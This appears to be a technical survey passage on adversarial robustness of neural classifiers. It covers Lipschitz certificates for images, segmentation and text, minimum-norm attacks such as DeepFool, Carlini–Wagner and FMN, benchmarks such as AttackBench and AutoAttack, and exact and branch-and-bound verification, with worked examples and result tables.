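In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert trained a 1-Lipschitz network for 3,000 passes without data augmentation. It reached nearly 100% certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, even at radius 1, but did much worse on test images. They also designed a single architecture that could either generalize or fit the data robustly, but not both at once. Depending on the loss, it reached 93.2% accuracy on unperturbed images or 61.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255.

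Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy at 36/255, with total training held constant. Extra computation alone helped much less. With long enough training, a convolutional network and a fully connected one performed about equally well, so building knowledge of image structure into the architecture seems to matter less for robust classification than for ordinary classification.

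Generated images may help less than real ones. Lai and colleagues added 4 million generated images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, doubling the training set more than six times, and BRONet gained about 8 points. The curve may also have been flattening already, as it does on MNIST when certified accuracy approaches 100%.

Prach and Lampert explain the need for data with the problem described earlier, in which one fragile feature reveals the label and a rule links the robust features to the label. With 27 input dimensions and a million training examples, every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51% on average over the possible rules. The 26 robust features have about 67 million combinations, so the training set covers at most 1.5% of them, and the algorithm can only guess the labels of the rest.

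CIFAR-10 shares some of this structure. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 principal components, ordered by how much the images vary along each. Removing the first 512 left only about 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network reached about 85% test accuracy on what remained. A robust classifier can't use such faint patterns. The first 16 components hold about 72% of the variance, but an ordinary network that used only those reached only 43%. When Prach and Lampert kept these 16 components and the faint ones but removed those in between, ordinary accuracy was 86% and certified accuracy was 35%.

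### Certificates for every pixel

Some networks label each pixel of an image, for example as road or pedestrian. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) certifies an upper limit on how many of these labels an attack can change. Each pixel has its own margin and radius, but the Lipschitz constant limits the combined change in all the pixels' scores. An ℓ2 attack of size ε can therefore change the labels of a group of pixels only if their squared radii add up to no more than ε².

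Suppose four pixels have radii of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and the attack has size 0.2. The attack could change any one of the first three labels, but not all three at once, because their squared radii add up to 0.06, which is more than the squared attack size of 0.04. At most two labels can change. To find the worst case for a full image, the method sorts the pixels by radius, from smallest to largest, and adds up the squared radii until the sum exceeds the squared attack size.

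Massena and colleagues certified 1024×1024-pixel images in under 0.1 seconds. They report that this is about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing, which obtains a Lipschitz bound by averaging over noisy inputs.

### Certificates in edit distance

Lipschitz certificates also work for text, with edit distance in place of a norm. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) bounds how much a single edit can change the scores of a convolutional text classifier. Its method, LipsLev, extends edit distance to the lists of vectors inside the network. Replacing a vector adds the distance between the old and new vectors to the total, and inserting or deleting one adds its length.

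Each layer then has a Lipschitz constant. For the first layer, which turns characters into vectors, this constant is the larger of the longest vector's length and the greatest distance between two vectors. A convolution that looks at ten neighbouring positions can spread one edit over ten outputs, so its constant is at most the sum of the norms of its ten weight matrices. LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's constant during training, which makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz in edit distance. A margin of 2.5 then certifies the label against two edits, because the radius rounds down to a whole number.

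For a single edit, one can also test every possible altered text, up to 85,686 for one input. This gives the exact robust accuracy and shows how far the certified accuracy falls below it.

| Dataset | Unperturbed | One edit, exact | One edit, certified | Two edits, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
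| Fake-News (50 articles) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

On AG-News, the method certifies about five eighths of the texts that are robust to one edit. Computing the certificate takes about 0.01 seconds per text, while testing every edit takes 29 seconds. Longer texts are easier to certify, probably because one character matters less in them.

The constraint greatly reduces accuracy. On held-out SST-2 reviews, one version of the network reached 87.2% accuracy with ordinary training but 66.6% with the constraint. Replacing the limit with a moderate penalty on large Lipschitz constants gave 81.6% accuracy, but only 0.1% of the reviews could be certified. A strong penalty reduced accuracy to 57.5%, barely better than always giving the same answer.

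LipsLev does not yet work for transformers because attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Most transformers also group characters into tokens first, and a single edit can change how a whole word is split.

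## Searching for the smallest label-changing perturbation

A certified radius is a lower bound on an input's distance to the decision boundary, and the size of a successful adversarial perturbation is an upper bound. The upper bound's closeness to the true distance depends on how well the attack searches for small perturbations.

For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the attack tries to solve

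$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) \neq y, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

The exact formula for linear classifiers works because their boundaries are flat. A deep network's boundary is curved and has no simple equation, so the problem has no closed-form solution. Gradient descent cannot handle the label constraint directly either, as Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench*, because a label either changes or does not. Many attacks therefore follow the gradient of the margin

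$$L(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x),$$

which is positive while the label is correct and negative once it is wrong. The search can still end at a local optimum, a boundary point that is closer to $x$ than the points around it but not the closest overall.

### DeepFool and SuperDeepFool

DeepFool, the iterative method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies the linear formula repeatedly:

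1. Calculate every class score and its gradient at the current point.
2. Pretend that the network is linear, and use the formula to find the rival class with the nearest boundary.
3. Move to that boundary.
4. Repeat until the label changes, then lengthen the whole perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary.

For one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, while the earlier method of Szegedy and colleagues took over 50 seconds and found slightly larger perturbations. But DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

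Suppose the score is $v - u^2$ for an input $(u, v)$, and the input is (0.5, 1.25). The score is 1 and its gradient is (−1, 1), so DeepFool moves to (1, 0.75). The label changes there, at an ℓ2 distance of 0.71, but the step overshoots the boundary. The nearest boundary point, (1, 1), is only 0.56 away, in a slightly different direction.

Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) found both errors in real networks and corrected them in *SuperDeepFool*. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they could typically shorten DeepFool's perturbations by about 10% before the label changed back. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation should also be parallel to the gradient at the boundary, giving a cosine of 1 between the two, but DeepFool's average cosine was 0.14.

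Their method runs DeepFool until the label changes, then keeps only the part of the perturbation parallel to the gradient at the new point. In the example, the gradient at (1, 0.75) is (−2, 1), so the perturbation (0.5, −0.5) becomes (0.6, −0.3). This points exactly towards the nearest boundary point, and shortening it until it reaches the boundary leads to that point, (1, 1). On the ResNet-18, the correction raised the average cosine to 0.72.

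A perturbation can pass both tests and still not be the smallest. From the input (0, 1), DeepFool moves straight to (0, 0), which is on the boundary, and this perturbation is parallel to the gradient. Its length is 1, but two other boundary points are only 0.87 from the input.

### A penalty with a searched weight

The Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), turns the label constraint into a penalty. *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018) gives its ℓ2 version as

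$$\min_w \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} f_i(x') - f_t(x'),\, -\kappa\Big), \qquad x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1).$$

The tanh function keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, so the attack can search over $w$ without constraints. The second term falls as the target class $t$'s score approaches the highest score among the other classes. The constant κ sets how far the target's score should exceed the others, and a search for the smallest perturbation uses κ = 0.

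The weight $c$ is hard to choose. In the earlier linear example, the score is 20 and falls by at most 5 per unit of ℓ2 distance, so the boundary is 4 units away. With $c = 1$, the objective is lowest at a distance of 2.5, where the label has not changed. Any $c$ of at least 1.6 puts the minimum at the boundary. In a deep network, the right weight differs from image to image, so the attack runs repeatedly and narrows down $c$ by binary search. In tests by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, this took up to 90,000 gradient calculations per image.

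Attacks using the ℓ0 and ℓ∞ norms need extra steps because these norms are not fully differentiable. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the ℓ0 version repeatedly runs the ℓ2 attack on a restricted set of pixels until the attack can no longer change the label.

In the original tests on CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack found a mean ℓ2 distance of 0.17 for the easiest wrong class, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later measured a median of 0.15 for DeepFool on a similar network. Much of the original gap may therefore come from the implementation or from comparing means rather than medians.

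### An adaptive radius

Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), from Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021) in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, needs no penalty weight. It changes the radius during the search:

1. Estimate the distance to the boundary with the linear formula and use it as the first radius.
2. Take a gradient step that lowers the margin, then trim the perturbation to fit the radius and the valid pixel range.
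3. If the label has changed, record the perturbation if it is the smallest so far, and shrink the radius by a small fraction. If the label has not changed but did so earlier, enlarge the radius by that fraction.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller adjustments.

If the attack succeeds at a radius of 0.50 and the fraction is 5%, the next radius is 0.475. If the attack fails there, the radius rises to about 0.499. The perturbed input repeatedly crosses the boundary as it moves towards a boundary point closer to the original input.

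FMN generalizes an earlier ℓ2 attack, Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN), to the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. FMN usually came within 10% of its final result in under 100 iterations.

### Walking along the boundary from a distant start

The attacks described so far usually start at the original image, where some robust networks have almost flat scores and the gradient gives little guidance. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, start on the far side of the boundary instead:

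1. Take an image that the network gives a different label, such as the nearest one in the dataset.
2. Use binary search on the line between the two images to find the boundary.
3. Estimate the local direction of the boundary from the gradient of the margin.
4. Find the step along the boundary that brings the point closest to the original image. Limit its length so that the linear estimate stays accurate, and keep all pixels in range.
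5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

On an adversarially trained MNIST network, this attack found a median ℓ2 distance of 1.15, compared with 3.24 for Carlini–Wagner and 1.59 for DDN. Under ℓ∞ changes of 0.33, the same network kept 49.1% accuracy against this attack and 60.1% against PGD, the attack used in adversarial training. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the accuracies at radius 0.03 were almost equal, at 57.0% and 57.1%. A distant start therefore helps most on networks where other attacks miss small label-changing perturbations.

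The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) also stays near the boundary. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) says FAB is reliable because it has no step size to tune and isn't affected by multiplying all the scores by a constant.

### Attacks on few pixels and attacks that see only labels

The ℓ0 norm is hard for gradient methods because a count of changed pixels has no useful gradient. Cinà and colleagues ranked σ-zero, a gradient-based attack designed for the ℓ0 norm, as the best attack for it.

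Some attacks use only the predicted label, so they still work when gradients are unavailable or misleading. Like Brendel and colleagues' later method, the Boundary Attack follows the decision boundary towards the original image, but it does not use gradients. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced it as the first effective label-only attack for large image datasets. *Foolbox* (2017), which describes a software library of attacks, recommends the Boundary Attack for ℓ2 perturbations and the Pointwise Attack for ℓ0 perturbations. Brendel and colleagues describe label-only attacks as fairly reliable but slow.

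### Accuracy and cost

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared seven ℓ2 attacks on two ImageNet networks with 50 layers. One of them, ALMA, adjusts its penalty weight as it runs, which avoids the repeated runs that Carlini–Wagner requires.

| Attack | Ordinary network: median distance | Gradients | Adversarially trained network: median distance | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.31 | 23 | 1.36 | 34 |
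| Carlini–Wagner | 0.21 | 82,667 | 1.17 | 52,000 |
| DDN | 0.17 | 1,000 | 1.10 | 1,000 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 100 | 0.85 | 100 |
| FMN | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.82 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 0.10 | 900 | 0.81 | 900 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 37 | 0.80 | 49 |

The four best attacks find nearly the same distances, and SuperDeepFool needs far less computation than the other three. It is only slightly more accurate, and its own developers ran the comparison.

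No attack is best on every network. On an MNIST network trained for certified robustness, Pintor and colleagues found that Brendel and colleagues' attack changed a median of 94 pixels, while FMN changed only 5. But on the same network, DDN's median ℓ2 distance was 0.79, smaller than FMN's 0.94.

### Minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks

A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each image, so one run estimates robust accuracy at every radius. A fixed-budget attack such as PGD looks for the most damaging perturbation within one chosen radius. It succeeds or fails on each image, so one run estimates robust accuracy only at that radius.

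AutoAttack, the standard fixed-budget test, runs four attacks in sequence. Two are versions of APGD, the automatically tuned form of PGD, with different losses. The third is FAB and the fourth is the Square attack, which uses no gradients. One of the two losses divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

$$\frac{f_y - \max_{j \ne y} f_j}{f_{(1)} - f_{(3)}}.$$

For scores of 7, 4 and 1, with the first class correct, this ratio is 3/6, or 0.5. Doubling the scores leaves it at 0.5, so rescaling a network's outputs can't alone weaken the attack.

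RobustBench ranks published models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at one radius per norm. On CIFAR-10, the radius is 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. AutoAttack is therefore the natural choice for comparing a model with that leaderboard, or for testing it at a radius set by an application. The number of queries, meaning forward or backward passes through the network, depends on the model, because images misclassified under an early attack need no further testing. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack used between 192 and 7,006 queries per image on models that were new to their own method. Measuring accuracy at ten radii to plot a curve takes ten runs.

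A minimum-norm attack is the better choice when no single perturbation radius is well justified, or when the aim is to compare full curves of robust accuracy against radius. It also suits ℓ0 perturbations, which standard AutoAttack does not cover.

Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks can also work together. Cinà and colleagues turned fixed-budget attacks into minimum-norm ones by doubling or halving the radius until the attack succeeded at one radius and failed at another, then searching between the two. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replaced one of the attacks in AutoAttack, a fixed-budget test, with SuperDeepFool, a minimum-norm attack. This made the test up to three times faster. On five of six robust CIFAR-10 models, the measured robust accuracy was the same or lower, but on the sixth it was 0.8 points higher, so the faster test missed some perturbations that the original found.

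### AttackBench

Developers of new attacks usually choose their own models, settings and computing budgets for comparisons, which can favour their method. AttackBench runs all attacks on the same images and models and allows each at most 2,000 queries per image. Cinà and colleagues used it to test 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models.

They first build an attack frontier by keeping the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. An attack's optimality index then measures how close its curve comes to the frontier:

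$$\frac{\rho_0 \varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho_0 \varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{frontier}}},$$

where $\rho_0$ is accuracy on unperturbed images, $\varepsilon_0$ is the radius at which the frontier reaches zero, and each $A$ is the area under a curve up to that radius.

Suppose a model labels three images correctly. One attack finds distances of 1, 2 and 3, and another finds 2, 1 and 3. The frontier is 1, 1 and 3. Each attack has an area of 2, the frontier has an area of 5/3, and $\varepsilon_0$ is 3, so each attack scores (3 − 2)/(3 − 5/3), or 75%. Taking the smaller distance for each image would give a score of 100%.

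| Norm | Best attack on CIFAR-10 | Best attack on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% |
| ℓ∞ | APGD with target classes, 97.6% | APGD with target classes, 99.2% |

PDPGD is a primal–dual method that updates the perturbation and a penalty weight together. APGD did very well although it was designed for a fixed radius. The top attacks all reduce their step size during the search, and most rescale the gradient so that its length does not determine the step size. None reached 100%, so combining attacks gives smaller distances than any single attack.

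Different implementations of the same attack gave very different results. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, but the version in the ART library scored about 26%. By default, ART started the attack from five random points instead of one, which used up the queries before the search could try smaller radii. Under ℓ2 on ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 36.2% and the AdvLib version scored 95.9%, because the two used different default losses.

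Cinà and colleagues also found five coding faults, some of which made attacks crash. For example, the original code for Brendel and colleagues' attack crashed if its starting images had not changed the label. The Foolbox version of that attack succeeded on only about 40% of CIFAR-10 images, although the method had beaten its rivals in the original paper. Some libraries return the last perturbation instead of the smallest, and AttackBench corrects this error by tracking the best result itself. A poor attack result may therefore be due more to the software or its default settings than to the method.

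### Choosing a set of attacks

Scionis and colleagues used the optimality index to choose combinations of attacks. They tested the 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet models mentioned earlier on 1,000 images each under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Their pool contained seven minimum-norm attacks, including σ-zero, FMN, DDN, ALMA and a new version of APGD that adapts its radius as FMN does. Each attack could also target each of the nine most likely wrong classes, and all except DDN and ALMA could start from five random points.

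Running everything would be expensive, so they chose attacks greedily:

1. Start with no attacks.
2. For every attack, consider giving it more queries, in steps of 100 up to 1,000.
3. Divide the resulting gain in the average optimality index by the number of queries added.
4. Make the change with the largest gain per query, and repeat until the budget runs out.

If 100 more queries for one attack raise the index by 0.5 points, and 300 more for another raise it by 0.9 points, the first change is better because it raises the index more per query. The method produced sets of attacks with total budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger set extends the smaller one, so a researcher can start with 4,000 queries and continue later.

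For ℓ0, 3,200 of the smallest set's 4,000 queries go to σ-zero and its restarts. DDN ranked first for ℓ2 in AttackBench but appears in none of the sets. A strong attack adds little to a set if the other attacks already find the same perturbations.

Scionis and colleagues used 17 models to choose the attacks and the other 13 to compare the results with AutoAttack. The table gives the number of these 13 models on which the 12,000-query set matched or beat AutoAttack.

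| Norm | Over the whole curve | At AutoAttack's usual radius | Mean change in robust accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The largest improvement was on an ImageNet model at an ℓ2 radius of 3, where AutoAttack left 20.3% accuracy and the new set left 15.5%. Even the 4,000-query set left only 16.8%.

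The whole-curve comparison is somewhat biased towards the new sets, because the frontier comes from the same pool of attacks as the sets and because Scionis and colleagues had to estimate AutoAttack's curve by linear interpolation between ten radii. Comparing at a single radius avoids both problems. That comparison favours the new sets for ℓ2 and, less strongly, for ℓ1, but AutoAttack remains slightly better for ℓ∞ at the usual radius.

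If every attack in the pool misses a small perturbation, the frontier misses it too, so an attack can score 100% and still overestimate the distance. The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so a model with masked gradients could appear robust to all of them. The index also doesn't measure the gap between the frontier and the exact distance, which would require a verifier.

### Ranking models over the whole curve

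Scionis and colleagues rank models with a defence frontier, an imaginary model whose distance for each image is the largest measured for any real model. A model's score is the area under its curve divided by the area under this frontier. The best CIFAR-10 models scored 87.7% under ℓ∞ and 82.0% under ℓ2, so no model was the most robust on every image.

Many models change places in AutoAttack's ranking when the radius changes. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ∞ attacks had 70.3% robust accuracy, while one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together had 58.9%. Their curves cross at a larger radius, and the second model scored slightly higher over the whole curve, 60.4% to 59.5%. The best CIFAR-10 model over the whole ℓ∞ curve ranked third at the usual radius of 8/255.

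The choice of norm changes the ranking even more. The table gives the whole-curve ranks of five of the 20 CIFAR-10 models.

| Norms used in training | Rank under ℓ0 | Rank under ℓ1 | Rank under ℓ2 | Rank under ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

A whole-curve score doesn't replace the curve. Because the area is a mean distance, a model that is very robust on some images can score well even if it is fragile on others. The score also depends on which other models are in the comparison.

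Scionis and colleagues suggest saving computation by stopping attacks on a new model early if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000. More queries can only lower the new model's curve, so they cannot reverse the order. The lower curve does not prove that the new model is less robust, because the established model's curve is also an upper bound and a stronger attack might lower it further.

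### A procedure for measuring and reporting distances

The following procedure guards against the main errors described above:

1. **Set the rules first.** State the norm, the valid input range and the test images. Give every image that the model already misclassifies a distance of zero, and report accuracy on unperturbed images separately.
2. **Run several different attacks.** Combine methods that search in different ways, such as APGD with an adaptive radius, a primal–dual attack and a walk along the boundary. Add random restarts and target classes, and include at least one attack that uses no gradients. Record the software version, settings and number of queries.
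3. **Keep the smallest successful perturbation for each image.** Averaging each attack first and then choosing the best average throws away useful results. Run each altered image through the classifier again, after any clipping and rounding, to confirm that its label is wrong.
4. **Count the failures.** An attack that finds nothing provides no upper bound. Leaving failures out of the average makes the typical distance look too small. Pintor and colleagues treat these distances as infinite and report the median, which remains finite as long as the model is wrong, with or without an attack, on more than half the images.
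5. **Increase the budget until the curve stops falling.** A curve that still drops between 8,000 and 12,000 queries needs a longer search.
6. **Publish the whole curve.** Mark the usual radius on it and add the AutoAttack result there, so that readers can compare the model with the leaderboard.
7. **Report distances for each class and, where people are affected, each group.** Dooley (2022) warns in *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* that some classes, such as images of Black people, may be easier to attack across many models. An average can hide this. If 900 images have a distance of 1 and 100 images from one group have a distance of 0.2, the mean is 0.92 and the median is 1. An attack may also simply work better on one group than another, so Dooley pairs the attacks with lower bounds from randomized smoothing.

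## Computing the distance exactly and proving lower bounds

Attacks give upper bounds on the distance to the decision boundary. To compute the distance exactly or prove a lower bound, we have to show that no smaller perturbation changes the label, and there are infinitely many smaller perturbations. This is possible for ReLU networks because they consist of a finite number of linear pieces.

### A minimum over regions

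A ReLU unit is active if its input is positive, and otherwise its output is zero. Once we fix which units are active, every layer is linear, and so is the whole network. The inputs that share one pattern $s$ of active units form an activation region $R_s$, which has flat sides and a single linear score $w_s \cdot x + b_s$. For an input with a positive score, the exact distance is the smallest of the distances in the separate regions:

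$$\Delta(x) = \min_s \; \min_{x' \in R_s} \|x' - x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_s \cdot x' + b_s \le 0.$$

The inner problem is a linear program for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ and a convex quadratic program for ℓ2, and standard solvers handle both quickly. With more than two classes, we repeat the calculation for each alternative class.

Take a two-class network with two ReLU units and the score

$$f(x) = 2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

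At the input (0, 0.5), only the first unit is active and the score is 1.5.

| Active units | Score in the region | Nearest boundary point in ℓ2 | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 2 − x₁ − x₂ | (0.75, 1.25) | 1.06 | 0.75 |
| Both | 2 − 2x₁ | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 2 − x₁ + x₂ | (1, −1) | 1.80 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 2 | None | – | – |

The exact distance is therefore 1 in ℓ2 and 0.75 in ℓ∞.

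A linearized attack step, like those in DeepFool, uses only the formula for the score in the starting region. It moves the input to (0.75, 1.25), an ℓ2 distance of 1.06. That point is on the boundary, and the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so the attack stops there. It misses the closer boundary point in the neighbouring region, where the score falls more steeply.

The Lipschitz certificate, by contrast, underestimates the distance. Each of the two layers has a spectral norm of √2, so the score falls by at most 2 per unit of ℓ2 distance, and the certified radius is 1.5/2, or 0.75. This is too small because the score falls at that rate only over the second half of the path from the input to (1, 0.5).

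Checking every region is feasible for two units, but $k$ units have up to $2^k$ patterns. A network with 300 units, small by current standards, has up to about 10⁹⁰ patterns.

### The mixed-integer formulation

A mixed-integer program lets a solver search the patterns without listing them all. It gives each ReLU unit a variable $a$ that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. If the unit's input $z$ always lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$, these constraints force its output $y$ to equal ReLU($z$):

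$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le u\,a, \quad y \le z - l(1-a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

With $a = 1$ the constraints reduce to $y = z$, and with $a = 0$ to $y = 0$. For the ℓ∞ distance, the solver minimizes a number $t$ subject to these constraints and three other conditions: the linear equations between layers, $|x'_i - x_i| \le t$ for every input value, and a score of at most zero. In the example, it would set $a$ to 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second, and return $t = 0.75$.

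A unit that is active for every allowed input, or for none, needs no such variable. Tighter bounds $l$ and $u$ identify more of these units in advance, which shortens the search. Yuan, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *FormuEvo* that equivalent mixed-integer formulations can also differ in solving time by orders of magnitude. They use a language model to search for faster ones, and network verification is one of their test problems.

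### How hard the problem is

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that the problem remains NP-complete in the special case of deciding whether any ℓ∞ perturbation up to a given radius changes the label. Checking whether a given perturbation changes the label is easy, but no known algorithm can always find such a perturbation quickly. Their proof builds a ReLU network that evaluates a logical formula, so that finding a label-changing perturbation amounts to finding values that make the formula true.

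Robust training is harder still, because a defender needs weights for which *every* perturbation fails, while an attacker needs only one perturbation that works. Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether such weights exist is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, even for a single input. Most complexity theorists expect such problems to stay hard even for a computer that could solve NP-complete problems instantly. In the theorem, the problem specifies which weights are valid. Without some such restriction the question would be trivial, since a network with all its weights at zero never changes its label.

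These are worst-case results, so they don't establish how hard the problem is for a typical image classifier. Marro and Lombardi suggest that the asymmetry helps explain why attackers so often break new defences, but an average-case proof would need assumptions about the data and the training method.

They also describe a way to reverse the asymmetry. Their classifier, Counter-Attack, runs an exact attack on each input and flags the input if its distance to the boundary is at most ε. If an attacker changes an image's label by moving it up to ε, the original image is within ε of the altered one and has a different label, so Counter-Attack flags the altered image. To avoid being flagged, the attacker has to move the image further than ε, to a point more than ε from the boundary, and deciding whether such a point exists is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. However, the system also flags every unaltered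 input within ε of the boundary, so it is only practical for a network that is already fairly robust.

### Exact distances compared with attacks

Since exact distances take so much computation, it helps to know how close attacks come to them. Marro and Lombardi measured this in ℓ∞ on about 2,250 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset they trained three small architectures with three methods, two of them adversarial, for a total of 18 networks with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. They ran seven attacks on each image, including PGD, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and the method of Brendel and colleagues, and kept the smallest successful perturbation. They then computed the true distance with MIPVerify, a mixed-integer solver.

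| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean excess of the attack distance over the exact distance | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Images on which the difference was below 1/255 | 79.8% | 98.4% |
| Images left out because the solver did not reach the optimum | 11.95% | 16.30% |

The excess was also regular enough that one could correct most of it, since a straight line fitted to the attack distances predicted the exact distances with an average R² above 0.99. Faster settings, which took about eight hours on one desktop computer, did almost as well as the strong settings. The full experiment, including the exact solver, took about 45,000 processor-core hours.

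It is doubtful how far this carries over to large models. The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were only 48–56% accurate, and the networks in current robustness rankings are often a thousand times larger. Attacks may also do worst on the images that the solver could not finish. And an attack can fail completely on a network designed to defeat it. The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark of this kind, with label-changing inputs hidden from PGD. A simple entry that relied on PGD found none of these inputs, while the best verifier found 45.

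So for small networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the result is good evidence that a varied set of attacks gives nearly the right distance. For large networks, the same claim is a reasonable guess that nobody can yet check.

### Interval and linear bounds

A verifier usually starts with a cheaper question than the exact distance: can the score reach zero within a given radius? Interval bound propagation answers it by tracking the lowest and highest possible value of every unit. If a layer's inputs have midpoints $c$ and can vary by up to $\rho$ on either side, a linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ gives

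$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad \rho' = |W|\,\rho,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU is then applied to both ends of each interval.

In the example, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.55, the first unit's output is at most 1.6 and the second's is at most 0.6. The score is therefore at least 2 − 1.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the test is inconclusive. The bound is loose because the first unit reaches its maximum when $x_2$ is 1.05 and the second when $x_2$ is −0.05, and $x_2$ can't have both values at once. Intervals certify this input only for radii below 0.5.

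Linear bound propagation keeps track of how the units depend on the input. It encloses each uncertain ReLU between straight lines:

$$\alpha z \le \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The verifier substitutes these lines backwards from the score to the input, so opposing effects of the same pixel can cancel. At radius 0.55 in the example, the upper lines add up to about $x_1 + 0.45x_2 + 0.87$, which is at most 1.9, so the score stays above 0.1 and the label cannot change. Linear bounds certify every radius below 0.583, which is better than interval bounds achieve but short of 0.75.

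### Branch and bound

To close the remaining gap, a verifier can split the problem into cases. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, describe the usual procedure, which runs as follows for the example at radius 0.7:

1. Compute a lower bound on the score. Linear bounds give −0.35, which proves nothing.
2. Test the point where the bound is lowest, (0.7, 1.2). The real score there is 0.1, so this is a false alarm.
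3. Choose a ReLU unit and consider its two states separately. If the second unit is inactive, its output is exactly zero and the score is at least 0.1. If it is active, its output is exactly $x_1 - x_2$ and the score is at least 0.15.
4. Stop if every case has a positive bound, which is a proof, or if some test point really changes the label. Otherwise, split the unresolved cases again.

Here one split is enough, as it would be for any radius below the exact distance of 0.75. In a large network the number of cases can double with each additional unit that is split, so the order of the search matters. Fukuda and colleagues first search the cases that seem most likely to contain a label-changing input, judging by how negative the bound is and how many splits have been made. On 552 problems this was up to 24.7 times faster than existing verifiers. The speedup comes mainly when such an input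 exists, because proving that none exists still requires covering every case.

A verifier of this kind gives a yes-or-no answer at one radius. Bisection uses these answers to narrow down the distance, because a perturbation that fits within one radius also fits within any larger one. Suppose we know that the distance in the example is between 0.5 and 0.8. We test 0.65 and get a proof, so the distance is more than 0.65. We get another proof at 0.725, a label change at 0.7625 and a proof at 0.74375. These four calls narrow the range from 0.3 to less than 0.02, and ten would narrow it about a thousandfold. If the verifier runs out of time at some radius, the two bounds reached so far are still valid. An attack is a good way to find the first upper bound, since a tight bound saves calls.

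### What current verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 verifiers on hardware of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks, covering aircraft control and power grids as well as image classification. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer.

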